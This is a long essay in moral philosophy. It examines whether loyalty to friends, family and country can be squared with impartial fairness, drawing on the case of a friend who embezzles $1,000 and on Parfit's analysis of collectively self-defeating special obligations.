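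But the arrangement has to work for everyone. If the lifeguard at the next beach collapses, your lifeguard can no longer treat those swimmers as someone else's job. A rich country can therefore put its own poor first only as long as other countries are able to look after theirs. Some governments are too poor to do this, and stateless people have no government to do it for them. On Goodin's view, the rest of the world still owes them help, because nobody has effectively taken over the general duty. A rich country must then favor its own citizens less until everyone has adequate protection.

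This argument can support speaking up about the $1,000. Catching thieves is the job of managers and auditors, but they cannot act on what they don't know, and you may be the only person who knows. On this view, a friend's job is to give the help that only friends can give, which includes telling someone that they have to pay the money back. If the friend refuses, you have done what the arrangement requires of a friend, and you still have a duty to the people you work with.

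The comparison with lifeguards is less convincing for love than for work. Parents cannot swap children the way lifeguards can swap shifts. An impartialist can reply that children need lasting attachments, which makes swapping inefficient. This explains why parents should not swap, though it is probably not what they have in mind when they refuse.

### Loyal characters

Gronholz's *(Im)partiality* describes Annaleigh, whose friend Kelly is very upset after a breakup. Annaleigh could cook her dinner and comfort her, but she goes to a soup kitchen instead because she would help more people there. If Annaleigh does this whenever she could do more good elsewhere, she isn't really Kelly's friend. Friendship is valuable even on an impartial view, so that view gives people a reason not to keep checking whether each hour with a friend does the most good.

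Richard Hare developed this idea by separating two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow simple principles and habits learned growing up, such as standing by our friends and not stealing. At the critical level, we ask which habits would be best for everyone, giving equal weight to each person's interests. Hare illustrated the critical level with an "archangel" who has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses". People, by contrast, have little time and incomplete information, and they easily convince themselves that what suits them is best for everyone. So they do better by relying mostly on good habits, and loyalty is probably one of these.

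Hare's theory permits a lot of unreflective loyalty, but when good habits conflict, only critical thinking can decide between them. In the case of the embezzling friend, the habit of protecting your friends conflicts with the habit of not helping people get away with theft. You then have to decide at the critical level, where your friend's interests count no more than a stranger's. So the theory protects loyalty best when loyalty doesn't conflict with anything else we have learned to respect.

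In a 1984 article, Peter Railton described a "sophisticated" consequentialist, who wants to live in whatever way does the most good and realises that constant calculation won't achieve this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a person rarely thinks about consequences in general, and feels and acts much like anyone else. Her character over a lifetime needs to pass the impartial test, so she keeps her loyal dispositions as long as having them does more good than having different ones.

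Suppose that being a steadfast friend adds 100 units of happiness to the world over your lifetime, not counting the times it leads you to do less good than you could. On ten occasions you help a friend when helping a stranger would have produced 4 more units each time. The loss is 40 units, so the world is still 60 units better off than if you had never been steadfast. You cannot avoid this loss by abandoning your friends on just those ten occasions, because if they can expect that from you, you are not a steadfast friend. Impartial principles no longer justify this loyalty if the losses exceed 100 units, or if some other kind of character would do even more good.

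Consequentialists who judge single acts by their results still have to say that you acted wrongly on those ten occasions, even though you were right to become the sort of person who would act that way. When a loyal act does produce the best results, their theory makes it compulsory. Lange notes that we can read Railton's view as allowing partiality only when it is required. Most people think that they are sometimes permitted to favour a friend but don't have to. If we must always produce the best result, favouring a friend can be optional only when another act would do equally well.

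In the case of the stolen $1,000, the important comparison is between two kinds of loyal friend. One would hide your theft, and the other would refuse to hide it but would find you a lawyer and stand by you afterwards. The second provides nearly all the benefits of friendship with much less harm to everyone else. Railton's argument therefore seems to support loyalty to a friend, but not silence about the friend's theft.

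Impartial principles can also justify national loyalty. People who feel attached to their compatriots may be more willing to pay for hospitals and pensions, and might otherwise help nobody. That would justify encouraging national attachment, but not the kind that makes people refuse to help foreigners.

### Rules that everyone accepts

Rule consequentialism applies the impartial test to rules. In Brad Hooker's version, we compare how well things would go if people generally accepted different sets of rules, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. An act is right if the best set allows it, even when breaking the rule would do more good on this occasion. This theory can permit a loyal act without our having to show that the act, or the person's character, does the most good.

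Suppose a society could teach one of three rules about friends who embezzle. If people always reported a friend at once, fewer people might steal, but those who did would have good reason to confide in nobody, so nobody could talk them into stopping. The rule would also be hard to teach, because people are much less willing to report friends than strangers. A rule of never reporting a friend would protect nearly every embezzler. Under a third rule, people would give the friend a few days to confess and repay the money, and would report the theft if the friend didn't. Some thieves would take advantage of this, since they would only have to return the money if a friend caught them first. But thieves would probably return more of the money, and friends could still confide a good deal in each other.

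The third rule may well be best for a first theft of $1,000, although nobody has measured the effects of teaching it. Unlike the strictest view, it gives your friend a chance to put things right before you go to the manager. It doesn't permit indefinite silence, and the best rule for a stabbing probably wouldn't include a grace period.

Similar reasoning applies to rich countries. If every country helped only its own poor, the poorest people would depend entirely on the poorest governments. If every country put its own poor first but also gave a fixed share of its income abroad, most of the benefits of local responsibility would remain and the poorest would be much better off. The second rule would probably have better results if it were generally accepted. National preference would then be legitimate up to a point, and a larger share would leave less room for it.

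Human nature also affects how much morality can require of people. James Griffin argues that moral norms "are cut to fit agents like us", so an act beyond normal human motivation cannot be a duty. This may excuse a parent who cannot bring himself to leave his child in a burning building. It is a weaker defence of favouring compatriots, because some people can treat compatriots and strangers equally. A sizeable minority in the global survey did so, though the money was hypothetical.

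Rules also make loyalty more secure than calculation does. Suppose that by betraying your friend you could stop two other people from betraying theirs. Someone who wants as few betrayals as possible should do it. Rule consequentialism forbids it if the best rules include one against betraying friends, because it tells you to follow the rules yourself rather than maximise how often people follow them. This requirement makes the theory agent-relative, which is why the encyclopedia groups it with duty-based theories. Contractualists, who ask which principles people could reasonably accept, also start from an impartial standpoint and conclude that we may favour friends.

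Someone who chooses a rule for its results still has to obey it when it does harm. If you knew for certain that your friend would never steal again and that nobody would suffer from your silence, the rule might still require you to report the theft. An act consequentialist will ask why you should follow the rule here if you chose it for its results. The best answer is that people in your position nearly always think their friend is the exception. That is a good reason to distrust your certainty, but it doesn't answer the objection when someone really does know.

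### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought defences like these misunderstand what it is to love someone. He discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man's reason for saving her is that she is his wife and that a moral principle permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife would presumably have hoped that the thought of her would be enough to motivate him.

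Williams argued that some commitments, which he called ground projects, are so basic to who a person is that without them the person would have no reason to go on living, let alone to be moral. If he is right, a morality that requires people to give up their ground projects also takes away their reason to be moral.

Impartialists reply that a justification doesn't have to be a motive. A doctor may sit with a frightened patient out of kindness, while the hospital encourages her to do so because patients recover faster. The recovery rates justify the practice even though the doctor isn't thinking about them at the bedside. Similarly, the man can save his wife because he loves her, and philosophers can explain why a world with such husbands is better for everyone. Hare and Railton can both give this reply, because neither wants people to calculate at such moments.

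The reply answers the objection about the man's thoughts, but leaves a worry about what his loyalty depends on. If being a loving husband is justified only because it does the most good, new evidence could remove the justification. Suppose psychologists discovered that people without close attachments gave far more to strangers and were just as happy. The man would then have reason to try to love his wife less, although nothing about her or the marriage had changed. Critics such as Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argue that consequentialism alienates people from those they love, and a husband who understood that the justification for his loyalty depended on such evidence would have some cause to feel alienated.

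These critics need to do more than point out that the loyalty is conditional, because most people's loyalty is. Few would blame a woman for leaving her husband after finding out that he was a murderer. A condition seems wrong when it has nothing to do with the person one loves. A wife might accept that her husband's devotion depends on how she treats him, but probably not on the latest research into charitable giving.

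Impartialists can reply that such changes are unlikely. On Sidgwick's reasoning, your duty to a friend can change within an hour, as soon as a stranger needs you more. But whether a whole character is worth having depends on its results over many years, and the best rules for a society change only when a practice would have different results for nearly everyone. People's need for love and children's need for parents are among the least changeable facts about human beings, so the justification for marriage and parenthood looks safe for a long time. The justification for loyalty to a nation is less secure, because it depends more on how hard it is to help foreigners, and that has already changed.

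Still, such a lapse is possible, even if unlikely. Anyone who thinks the man would have good reason to save his wife whatever the research showed must believe, as partialists do, that loyalty has some basis besides its usefulness.

David Brink suggests that consequentialists could instead allow that morality is only one source of reasons. Saving his wife might then be morally wrong and still be what the man has most reason to do. This makes impartial morality easier to live with, but it doesn't morally justify his loyalty. It also doesn't fit the views of most consequentialists, who, according to the encyclopedia, did not intend a theory that people could often override.

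### The cost to outsiders

Impartial arguments settle much of the everyday conflict between fairness and loyalty. A stranger loses little when you read to your own child instead of hers, and she benefits when parents generally do this, because her child has a parent too. She can accept your partiality without caring about your family. The same reasoning applies to visiting a friend in hospital, or to a lifeguard who keeps to her own beach.

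Impartial principles also rule out any loyalty whose harm to outsiders outweighs its total benefit to everyone. If the manager is about to dismiss a junior clerk for the missing $1,000, none of the arguments above permits you to keep quiet, however old the friendship. The same principles rule out an official giving jobs to his cousins, even where most people would do the same, and a rich country spending its money on small comforts at home when a modest part of it could prevent many deaths abroad.

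Impartialists disagree about harder cases, such as a father who can save either his own child or two children he has never met. Godwin would tell him to save the two, unless his own child was likely to do more good than both of them. Railton could add that a father who saves his own child has the right character even if he acts wrongly. Hooker could permit the father's choice outright, but only if children do better in a society where parents accept a rule of protecting their own.

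## Does loyalty give moral reasons of its own?

Partialists think a father may save his own child instead of two strangers' children without asking which rules would be best for society. On their view, he has a moral reason to do so because the child is his, whatever those rules turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few partialists reject impartiality altogether. Most deny only that all of morality comes from it.

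They agree much less about what the father's reason is.

### Projects, relationships and persons

One account starts from Williams's ground projects, the commitments that make a person's life worth living. Nobody could keep these commitments while being impartial in everything, and morality cannot reasonably ask people to give them up. We may therefore sometimes put our own commitments first, including our commitments to other people.

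But this only gives us a permission. Lange imagines someone whose project is playing the drums. She may practise when she could be doing something more useful, but she may also give up the drums, and a father can't give up his daughter like that. Sarah Stroud answers that a friendship is a joint project, and that shared projects can create duties. Even so, the account seems to give the father the wrong reason for saving his daughter, which is that his own life would lose its meaning without her.

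Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny think the reason lies in the relationship. Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for itself, and not for what you get out of it, partly consists in seeing your friend's needs as giving you reasons that a stranger's needs don't. Someone who saw no such reasons might enjoy the friend's company, but wouldn't value the friendship. If people are also right to value some relationships in this way, the reasons are real. An impartialist can accept all this and add that people are right to value friendships because the world goes better when they do. To rule out that explanation, partialists need something like Kolodny's claim that relationships have final value, meaning they are worth valuing for their own sake.

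Simon Keller objects that a woman sitting up with her sick brother is thinking about her brother, not about their relationship. He takes her thoughts as a guide to her reasons because he thinks it would be depressing if people were systematically wrong about their reasons in such central cases. On his view, her reason is her brother's own value as a person. The relationship is only an "enabler", a background condition that lets a fact count as a reason for someone in particular. Similarly, a drowning man's danger gives you a reason to jump in only if you can swim, but your reason is his danger, not your ability to swim.

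But strangers are worth as much as the brother. If their worth gives the woman no reason to act, because the enabler is missing, then they have no claim on her for her brother's to take priority over. That is harder to believe than what Keller set out to explain. Kolodny can also answer Keller's original point, since one way to value a relationship is to pay attention to the person in it.

In *The scope and limits of partiality*, Jeske (2024) defends the relationship account and finds no compelling case against it in either of the other two accounts. She holds that we have fundamental reasons to care for those close to us, but also fundamental reasons to care for anyone in need, so the first kind alone cannot justify how partial people actually are. This looks like the most defensible form of partialism, one that counts loyalty as a real reason but treats how often it outweighs other reasons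 as a separate question.

The three accounts differ slightly on what matters in the case of the embezzling friend. If your reason comes from your projects, it depends on how badly you would take the loss of the friendship. If it comes from the relationship, it depends on whether reporting would betray that relationship. On Keller's account, you should consider the friend's own good, and getting away with theft isn't obviously good for anyone.

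### Loyalty to a community

The arguments so far don't cover loyalty to a country, which Alasdair MacIntyre defended in a 1984 lecture, *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* He argued that people learn morality in the form their own community gives it, that its rules make sense because of the goods that community's way of life makes possible, and that most people need the community's support to keep following them. Someone who detached themselves from every community would therefore lose their grasp of morality, so loyalty to one's community is a condition of being moral. MacIntyre admitted that this kind of patriotism is dangerous, because patriots can criticise their government but must exempt the nation itself, as a continuing project, from criticism.

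The premises plausibly describe childhood, but they don't establish the conclusion. Someone who learned arithmetic at a village school may owe the school some gratitude, but whether her sums are correct doesn't depend on the village. A community can also teach its children that foreigners count as much as they do.

In his 1982 article *Loyalties*, Andrew Oldenquist argued that loyalty to something depends on its being "mine", which no description of its qualities can capture. If you love your country because it is free and beautiful, you have the same reason to love any other free and beautiful country, and a reason to switch if you find a better one. A loyal person doesn't reason like this. Oldenquist also thought that loyalties are nested, from family up to the whole species, and that concern for humanity is itself loyalty to a very large group. Godwin had asked what magic there was in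 the pronoun "my", and Oldenquist's answer is roughly that morality can't exist without it.

Jeske (2025), in *Associative Obligations and Political Obligations*, doubts that obligations to the state can be modeled on obligations to friends and family. People who argue this way often assume that our obligations to friends and relatives don't arise from anything we choose to do, and then treat being born in a country as similar. She thinks this assumption is weaker than it first appears, because people become friends by doing things with and for each other. People who are citizens by birth don't acquire their citizenship that way.

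### My race

A racist can also say that advancing his race is the project that gives his life its point, that he values his tie to other white people for its own sake, and that a white community formed him. If these are good reasons for favoring a family or a country, partialists have to explain why they are bad reasons for favoring a race. Paul Gomberg raised this worry about countries in a 1990 article, *Patriotism is Like Racism*. The problem also arises in practice, since people in the global survey gave more to a stranger who shared their ethnic background.

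Partialists usually reply that only relationships that are valuable in themselves give reasons, and that belonging to the same race has no such value. This is surely true, but partialists who give this reply are assuming the answer. The racist values the tie, so a partialist who says he is wrong to value it needs to explain which ties are worth valuing.

Kolodny, as Nina Brewer-Davis sets out his view, distinguishes a shared history from a shared category. On this view, a traveller who is helped by many different people along the road owes each of them gratitude, and once he has repaid it he can move on. A second traveller, who gets exactly the same help from a single companion, has an open-ended reason to care about that companion. Kolodny thinks that long relationships "resonate" with the encounters that make them up, so a history of help calls for something like gratitude, but deeper and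 more lasting. Two white strangers have no such history and share only a category, like people with the same blood type.

This distinguishes friendship from race without appealing to impartiality, and it is the best reply partialists have. But it leaves out most compatriots, because they never meet. Kolodny includes them by adding a second principle, that people who have a similar history with the same institution or culture have reason for solidarity. A racist can use that principle too, because in a segregated society white people share schools, clubs and churches that exclude everyone else.

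Some racists are friends with each other. Brewer-Davis discusses the similar case of two pirates who plunder merchant ships together. One has nursed the other through scurvy, and the other has whittled him a peg-leg. Kolodny excludes pirates because plundering calls for guilt and repair, not loyalty. Brewer-Davis replies that his principle doesn't imply this, because a history of encounters resonates whether they were kind or nasty, and most relationships contain both. Her own view is that encounters matter because the people in them influence each other and so become psychologically connected. This gives the pirates some reason to favour each other, though it still gives none to strangers of the same race.

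Another way to decide which loyalties give moral reasons is to ask whether people chose the relationship. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jeske's 2008 book *Rationality and Moral Theory* limits reasons of intimacy to relationships that people enter voluntarily. This excludes race, which nobody chooses, but it also excludes a brother you have never met and a country you merely happened to be born in. Many partialists would find those last two exclusions unacceptable.

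The remaining reply is that no relationship permits injustice. The pirates may nurse each other, but they may not rob anyone. This is right, and it relies on an impartial standard, because what their victims are owed doesn't depend on whose friends they are. The reply also misses some cases. A man who gives all his spare money to poor people of his own race may be taking nothing that anyone else had a right to. To criticise him, partialists have to appeal again to shared history and say that, without it, he has no special reason to prefer these strangers to others in greater need.

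So partialists can explain, without appealing to impartial principles, why friendship gives reasons that race doesn't, but they need those principles to explain what loyal friends may do to everyone else. This doesn't refute their view, because impartial principles can limit the reasons loyalty gives without being their source. Similarly, a promise to kill someone doesn't bind you, but that doesn't show that the wrongness of killing is what makes other promises binding.

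### Putting a number on it

Scheffler proposed a limit of another kind in 1982. His "agent-centred prerogative" lets people give their own interests extra weight, up to a point. Let *b* be the good you would do by pursuing your own projects, *g* the greater good you could do for others instead, and *M* the extra weight. You may choose the smaller good if

*b* ≥ *g*/*M*

With *M* = 5, you may spend an evening on something worth 10 units to you unless you could have used the evening to give other people more than 50. To cover close relationships, we can let *b* include the good of your friends and family. You may then give two units to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, because two is well over a fifth of five. If *M* were 2, you could not, because two is less than half of five. With *M* = 5, the father may save his own child instead of up to five other children, but if there are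 six he must save the six.

The same number is quite strict when applied to countries. If the value of an extra dollar is again inversely proportional to income, a donor could favor a compatriot over someone living on $2 a day only if the compatriot lived on $10 a day or less.

The prerogative only permits the father to save his child, so it doesn't capture the thought that he ought to. That would take a second number, to mark where the duty ends and the mere permission begins. For example, he might have to save his own child over up to three others, be free to choose if there were four or five, and have to save the others if there were six.

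The value of *M* is hard to settle. If *M* is 1, the formula gives the strict view, and if *M* has no upper limit, a trivial benefit to a friend could outweigh any disaster. Scheffler defends a prerogative because people naturally care about their own lives out of proportion to how much those lives matter from a detached point of view, and he thinks morality should make room for this. That supports a value above 1 but doesn't favour 5 over 4. The survey's ratio of 1.7 describes how people divide money, not how they should. We could instead ask what value of *M* people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the friend or the stranger. This might well produce a number, but an impartial test would then decide how much loyalty is allowed.

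There may be no single number for how much more a father may weigh his child's good than a stranger's. Many people who think he may save his child instead of five others would be uneasy if he bought the child a toy with money that could do five times as much good elsewhere. Partialists can reasonably say that the strength of a reason is a matter of judgement, as it is with promises, but they then have to admit that two thoughtful people can judge differently and have no way to settle it.

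Shelly Kagan found a more serious fault. The formula seems to permit harming people for your own benefit, because it compares amounts of good and ignores how you get them. With *M* = 5, you could take something worth 50 units to a stranger because it was worth 10 to you. The formula might also permit the embezzlement, since $1,000 could easily be worth more to your friend than a fifth of what it is worth to the firm.

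### Whose money it is

The prerogative must therefore apply only to what is yours to give. Newey (2022), in *Fairness and close personal relationships*, points out that an official who steers a government contract to a friend misuses public funds, and that a friend he refuses to favour has no grounds for complaint. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine similarly argues that returning favours is good manners between two friends, but excludes others when several people have a right to bid for something.

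You could therefore lend your friend $1,000 to repay the firm, even though a charity might do more good with it, but if you ran the firm's accounts, you could not write the $1,000 off. Keeping quiet falls somewhere between the two, because you spend none of the firm's money but help your friend keep it. How you found out also matters, although it doesn't change the strength of the firm's claim to its money. A bookkeeper who notices the gap in the ledger learned about it because the firm pays her to look, so she holds that knowledge in trust. If your friend told you over dinner, you know only because of the friendship, and you have a better case for keeping the confidence.

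A confidence like that matters a good deal on the view Jeske defends in *Loyalty and the Selves We Are as Friends*. Friends create a private space where they can be themselves, and where each is someone he or she cannot be elsewhere. Disloyalty threatens that space and the self that belongs to it, so you can lose more by betraying a friend than by betraying your country. But Jeske adds that this loss doesn't settle what you ought to do.

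Loyalty may also affect what you believe. Keller and Stroud both argue that good friends resist unfavourable evidence about each other. Stroud thinks we put more effort into explaining such evidence away, and that we should. With the embezzling friend, this could lead you to ask whether someone had approved the payment, which is worth asking anyway. It becomes a problem if you learn that no one had and you keep looking for excuses.

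### Fairness between friends

Loyalty and fairness sometimes require the same thing. On John Broome's theory, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Others, such as Hooker and Garrett Cullity, think it means responding to the relevant features of a situation and ignoring the rest. Neither theory by itself explains where claims come from or which features are relevant. Newey argues that close relationships are one source, because they create reasonable and legitimate expectations.

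In one of Newey's examples, Jenny can pay for medical treatment either for her sister or for strangers whose need is slightly greater. If Jenny only compares their needs, her sister could say, "But that's not fair. I'm your sister!" Newey thinks the sister would be right that strict impartiality is unfair to her, because it ignores her relationship to Jenny, which is relevant.

Another example comes from Patrick Tomlin. A divorced father has done everything he owes his two daughters. One day he takes the elder to the zoo in his two-seater sports car. Nobody had a claim to the trip, so on Broome's theory there is nothing unfair about it. But the younger daughter seems to have a complaint that the other children in the street don't have. Newey's explanation is that she is his daughter too, and daughters can legitimately expect their father to treat them roughly equally. Here a special relationship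 creates a demand for equal treatment that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Newey distinguishes legitimate expectations from accurate predictions. Boys in a society that favours boys may correctly predict better treatment than their sisters, but she denies that they are entitled to it. She follows T. M. Scanlon, who holds that everyone has reason to reject policies that arbitrarily favour some people over others. Her argument therefore again relies on an impartial standard, this time to decide which expectations are legitimate.

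Your friend at work might also say that reporting the theft is unfair because you are friends. That complaint would have some merit if you went straight to the manager, since friends can reasonably expect a warning and a chance to explain, though not help in hiding a theft. You may have a complaint too, since it is unfair for a friend to ask you to risk your job over money you didn't take.

### When neither choice is best

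If fairness and loyalty give different kinds of reasons, there may be no common measure for comparing them. We can compare them in some cases, since the tip jar and the stabbing are easy to decide, but it is doubtful whether we can in the cases between those extremes.

Suppose you have thought hard about the $1,000 and can't say that either reporting or silence is better. If they were exactly equal, any small change should tip the balance, so reporting would be right if your friend had taken $1,010. Hardly anyone would find the extra $10 decisive. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, conclude from cases like this that the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Ruth Chang thinks they are still comparable, because options can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equal. A sceptic can say that there is a right answer and you just don't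 know it. The argument doesn't rule this out, because someone who is unsure how much each consideration weighs wouldn't be moved by $10 either.

Lange describes a view on which partiality is optional because impartial and personal reasons are incommensurable. You have reasons to do what is best impartially and reasons to do what is best from your own point of view, and when they conflict, you may act on either. This avoids the need to find a value for *M*, but it also removes the upper limit on partiality, so you would be allowed to let six children drown to save your own child's bicycle. To rule that out, the view has to allow some comparisons between the two kinds of reasons.

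Some choices are still unacceptable when no option is best. Staying silent at work while refusing ever to speak to your friend again protects neither the firm nor the friendship. A series of choices can also go wrong even when each one seems fine. Suppose a friend invites you to dinner and a concert, and you decline to volunteer at a shelter instead. Later you drop the shelter for dinner alone. If friendship and charity are incommensurable here, you could defend each decision separately, but you have given up the concert for nothing. This gives people who face such choices a reason to stick to their decisions.

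Weighing correctly may not end the conflict either. *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity* (Dietz 2021) discusses a case in which two people are about to rescue two strangers when one rescuer learns that her own child is in danger and that she can't do both. Dietz argues that she ought to save her child, although the two rescuers together ought to save the strangers, because the child gives her a reason that the pair doesn't have. So the pair can fail to do what it ought to do even when she does what she ought to. The conflict could remain even if the pair took its members' children into account. If the two people in danger were the other rescuer's children, the pair would have even more reason to save them, and she would still have reason to save her own.

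Even the right choice can leave us owing something to someone, which philosophers call moral residue. Broome imagines having to choose someone for a mission that will probably kill whoever goes. One candidate is more likely than the others to carry it out well, though no more likely to survive. It may be right to send her, but it is unfair that she had no chance of staying behind. Newey suggests that when we have to be unfair to someone close to us, an explanation and an apology can at least reduce the hurt.

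Regret makes sense in such cases because what you gain doesn't replace what you lose. If you take $20 instead of $10, you have no reason to miss the ten, but if you report your friend, the firm's $1,000 doesn't replace the friendship. Such regret doesn't show that the values are incommensurable, since you could reasonably regret missing a friend's wedding to pull a stranger out of a burning car, even though the stranger's life was clearly more important. Hare could say that the regret is just a sign of good habits. A partialist would say it is also accurate, because your friend had a claim on you that you didn't meet.

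Whether you report the theft or stay silent, you may owe someone an apology. If you report it, you can tell your friend yourself, explain why, and offer whatever help they will still accept. If you stay silent, you can't apologise to the colleagues who came under suspicion without telling them what you know.

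## What happens when everyone puts their own group first?

Even if loyalty gives people moral reasons of its own, a loyal person should care about what happens when everyone else is loyal too. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1979) asked whether people could achieve their moral aims less well by doing exactly what they believe they ought to do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that this often happens and that special obligations are a common cause. He used "common-sense morality" to mean the ordinary view that these obligations come before helping strangers, within limits. For example, a parent shouldn't save her child from a bruise instead of saving a stranger's life.

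### Two loyal parents

Anna and Ben are strangers who can't communicate. Each can give their own child a benefit worth 1 or the other's child a benefit worth 2. This is Parfit's case with invented numbers.

| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Anna's child |
|---|---|---|
| Anna helps her own child | Anna's child 1, Ben's child 1 | Anna's child 3, Ben's child 0 |
| Anna helps Ben's child | Anna's child 0, Ben's child 3 | Anna's child 2, Ben's child 2 |

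Anna wants her child to do well. If Ben helps his own child, Anna's child gets 1 if she is loyal and nothing if she isn't. If Ben helps Anna's child, her child gets 3 if she is loyal and 2 if she isn't. Loyalty is better for her child whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both stay loyal and each child gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both parents had helped the other's child. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The usual examples involve selfish people, but Anna and Ben may not be selfish at all.

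Parfit calls a moral theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. The failure is collective because Anna's loyalty alone benefits her child, and the loss appears only when Ben is loyal too. It is direct because the acts the theory requires cause the loss. Consequentialism defeats itself only indirectly, through the constant calculation that Railton's sophisticated consequentialist gives up.

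An agent-neutral theory, which gives everyone the same aim, can't be directly self-defeating. If Anna and Ben both wanted children in general to do well, each would help the other's child, since that adds 2 to the total instead of 1. When people share an aim and together achieve it as fully as they can, none of them could have served it better by acting differently, so they have all followed the theory. Loyalty is self-defeating in Anna and Ben's case because it gives them different aims.

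Some parents will say they want to look after their children themselves, and that a stranger's help is no substitute. Parfit has a version of the case that allows for this. Suppose each parent could either spend a free hour with their own child or cover the other's shift, which would give the other parent two free hours. If both refuse to swap, each gets one hour with their child instead of two.

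### Ten fishing families

Parfit admits that two-person cases are rare, because people can usually talk to each other or expect to meet again, but cases with many people are common. In his main example, poor fishermen are overfishing a lake to feed their children. Each fisherman's children eat slightly better if he catches all he can, whatever the others do, but all the children go much hungrier if nobody holds back. Governments can likewise leave all their citizens worse off when each puts its own citizens first. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, points to climate change, where people may favour their own family's comfort even though the harm to everyone is greater.

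Suppose ten families share the lake. If one fisherman holds back, his own family gets 1 unit less food, but the fish he leaves behind breed, and each of the ten families later gets 0.3 units more. His family ends up 0.7 units worse off, although the fish he left provide 3 units in all. If all ten hold back, each family loses 1 unit and gains 3, so it ends up 2 units better off than if nobody had.

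Parfit proposes to revise common-sense morality for cases like this. Ideally, when loyalty is self-defeating, everyone should do whatever better achieves each person's loyal aims. In practice some people won't, so he adds a threshold, *k*, the smallest number of people whose cooperation leaves even their own families better off than if nobody cooperated. On the lake, each fisherman who holds back loses 1. He gains 0.9 if three hold back and 1.2 if four do, so *k* is 4. A fisherman should hold back if he believes at least four people, including himself, will do so.

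We still need a moral rule here, because a father's love for his children won't make him hold back. When the other nine hold back, his family gains 2 units if he does too and 2.7 if he doesn't. If he didn't, he would feed his children better at the expense of his neighbours' children.

Someone who was impartial in every decision would hold back even if nobody else did, because losing 1 unit to produce 3 is worth it when every child counts equally. But Parfit's revised parent gives up the priority of his own children only when enough others do the same and his children are better off as a result. In all other cases, he can be as loyal as before.

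Parfit also thinks it is sometimes better for people to remain unable to follow the revised morality. In one example, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If each saves one of their own, two children live, although six could have. Parfit accepts this result because parents who could do otherwise might not love their children, and it is better on the whole that parents love their children. He thinks governments have less excuse and should be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

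### Is self-defeat a fault?

Selfishness also defeats itself in a prisoner's dilemma, but Parfit doesn't think this refutes the view that the rational thing to do is whatever is best for yourself. That view is only meant as advice for individuals, and it is correct advice for each of them. He thinks morality is different because it is about how we should all act. Most theories of morality agree, including Kant's. Kant holds that you should do only what you could rationally want everyone to do. Anna could not rationally want all parents to put their own children first in cases where this is worse for every child, including hers.

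He also argues from loyalty alone. If Anna and Ben could talk, Anna could do the most for her child by promising to help Ben's child if he promised to help hers. Her special obligation to her child would then require her to make that promise, and once she had made it, she ought to keep it. So under common-sense morality, people should already adopt the revision whenever they can make such an agreement.

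Arthur Kuflik went further and argued that common-sense morality needs no revision, because ordinary people already think that the fishermen should try to agree on limits and that it is unfair to fish freely while others hold back. Adams (1989) says in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* that Parfit came to accept this point. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, lists three other philosophers who think that common-sense morality already contains what it needs to avoid defeating itself. If they are right, Parfit has explained why loyal people should accept a part of common-sense morality that goes against their loyalties, but he hasn't found a mistake in common-sense morality.

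Hammerton also considers the complaint that the revision is a patch, designed to remove one embarrassing set of cases. He replies that it corrects a more general error: looking only at the effects of each person's act and ignoring what people do together, as when fishermen empty the lake though no single one of them does. This seems a good reply, though not every philosopher agrees that looking only at individual acts is an error.

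Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, thinks self-defeat is a serious objection to a moral theory if morality is concerned with the cases in which it arises and some revision of the theory would remove the problem. He believes both conditions hold in Parfit's cases. Adams doubts that self-defeat matters so much. Parfit judges a morality by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly, which will never happen, and Adams calls this requirement "implausibly romantic". He thinks it would be more worrying if teaching a morality in schools and encouraging it in public had bad results by that morality's own standards. Because people who learn a morality don't follow it perfectly, a morality can pass one test and fail the other.

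Adams also questions whether loyal people have the kind of aim that Parfit describes. A doctor may be committed to doing her best for the patient in front of her, even if this stops her from earning money for equipment that would help her future patients more. She isn't trying to maximise how much good doctoring she does over her career, so she hasn't failed if her choice reduces it. Similarly, Anna's duty might be to look after her child now, whatever the overall result.

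This point is strong for duties such as keeping faith with a client, but weaker for duties such as feeding one's children. A fisherman who learned that his loyalty had left his children malnourished would find little comfort in having always acted as a loyal father. Parfit claims that such results matter to loyal people themselves, which is surely true for food and safety.

Chappell raises a different doubt, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Humanity is in a prisoner's dilemma with an alien that cares only about making paperclips. If both sides cooperate, they save two billion lives and two paperclips, and if neither does, they save one billion lives and one paperclip. But whatever the alien does, our cooperation means a billion fewer lives saved and two more paperclips. If the alien's choice doesn't depend on ours, it seems wrong to cooperate. Chappell suggests that cooperation may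 matter only as a way to achieve worthwhile goals, and that morality may be less about collective success than Parfit thought. Anna and Ben's case can't settle this, because the cooperative act is also the one that does a child the most good.

### People with nothing to offer

Suppose Clara, who is too poor to help anyone else's child, takes Ben's place. Anna can still give her own child 1 or Clara's child 2, and the child she doesn't help gets 0. Since Clara can't help Anna's child, nothing the two could do together would be better for that child than Anna's loyalty. Her loyalty therefore isn't self-defeating, and Parfit's revision doesn't apply.

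We can state the condition generally. Suppose Anna can give her own child *a* or the other child *b*, and the other parent can give their own child *c* or Anna's child *d*. If both are loyal, the children get *a* and *c*. If both help the other's child, Anna's child gets *d* and the other child gets *b*. Loyalty is self-defeating only if

*d* > *a* and *b* > *c*

An impartial Anna would help the other child whenever *b* is greater than *a*, regardless of *d*, the good that the other parent can do for Anna's child. In Clara's case *d* is 0, and it would still be 0 if Anna could do Clara's child a hundred times as much good as her own. Common-sense morality might then require Anna to help because it limits the priority parents may give their own children, not because giving that priority would be self-defeating.

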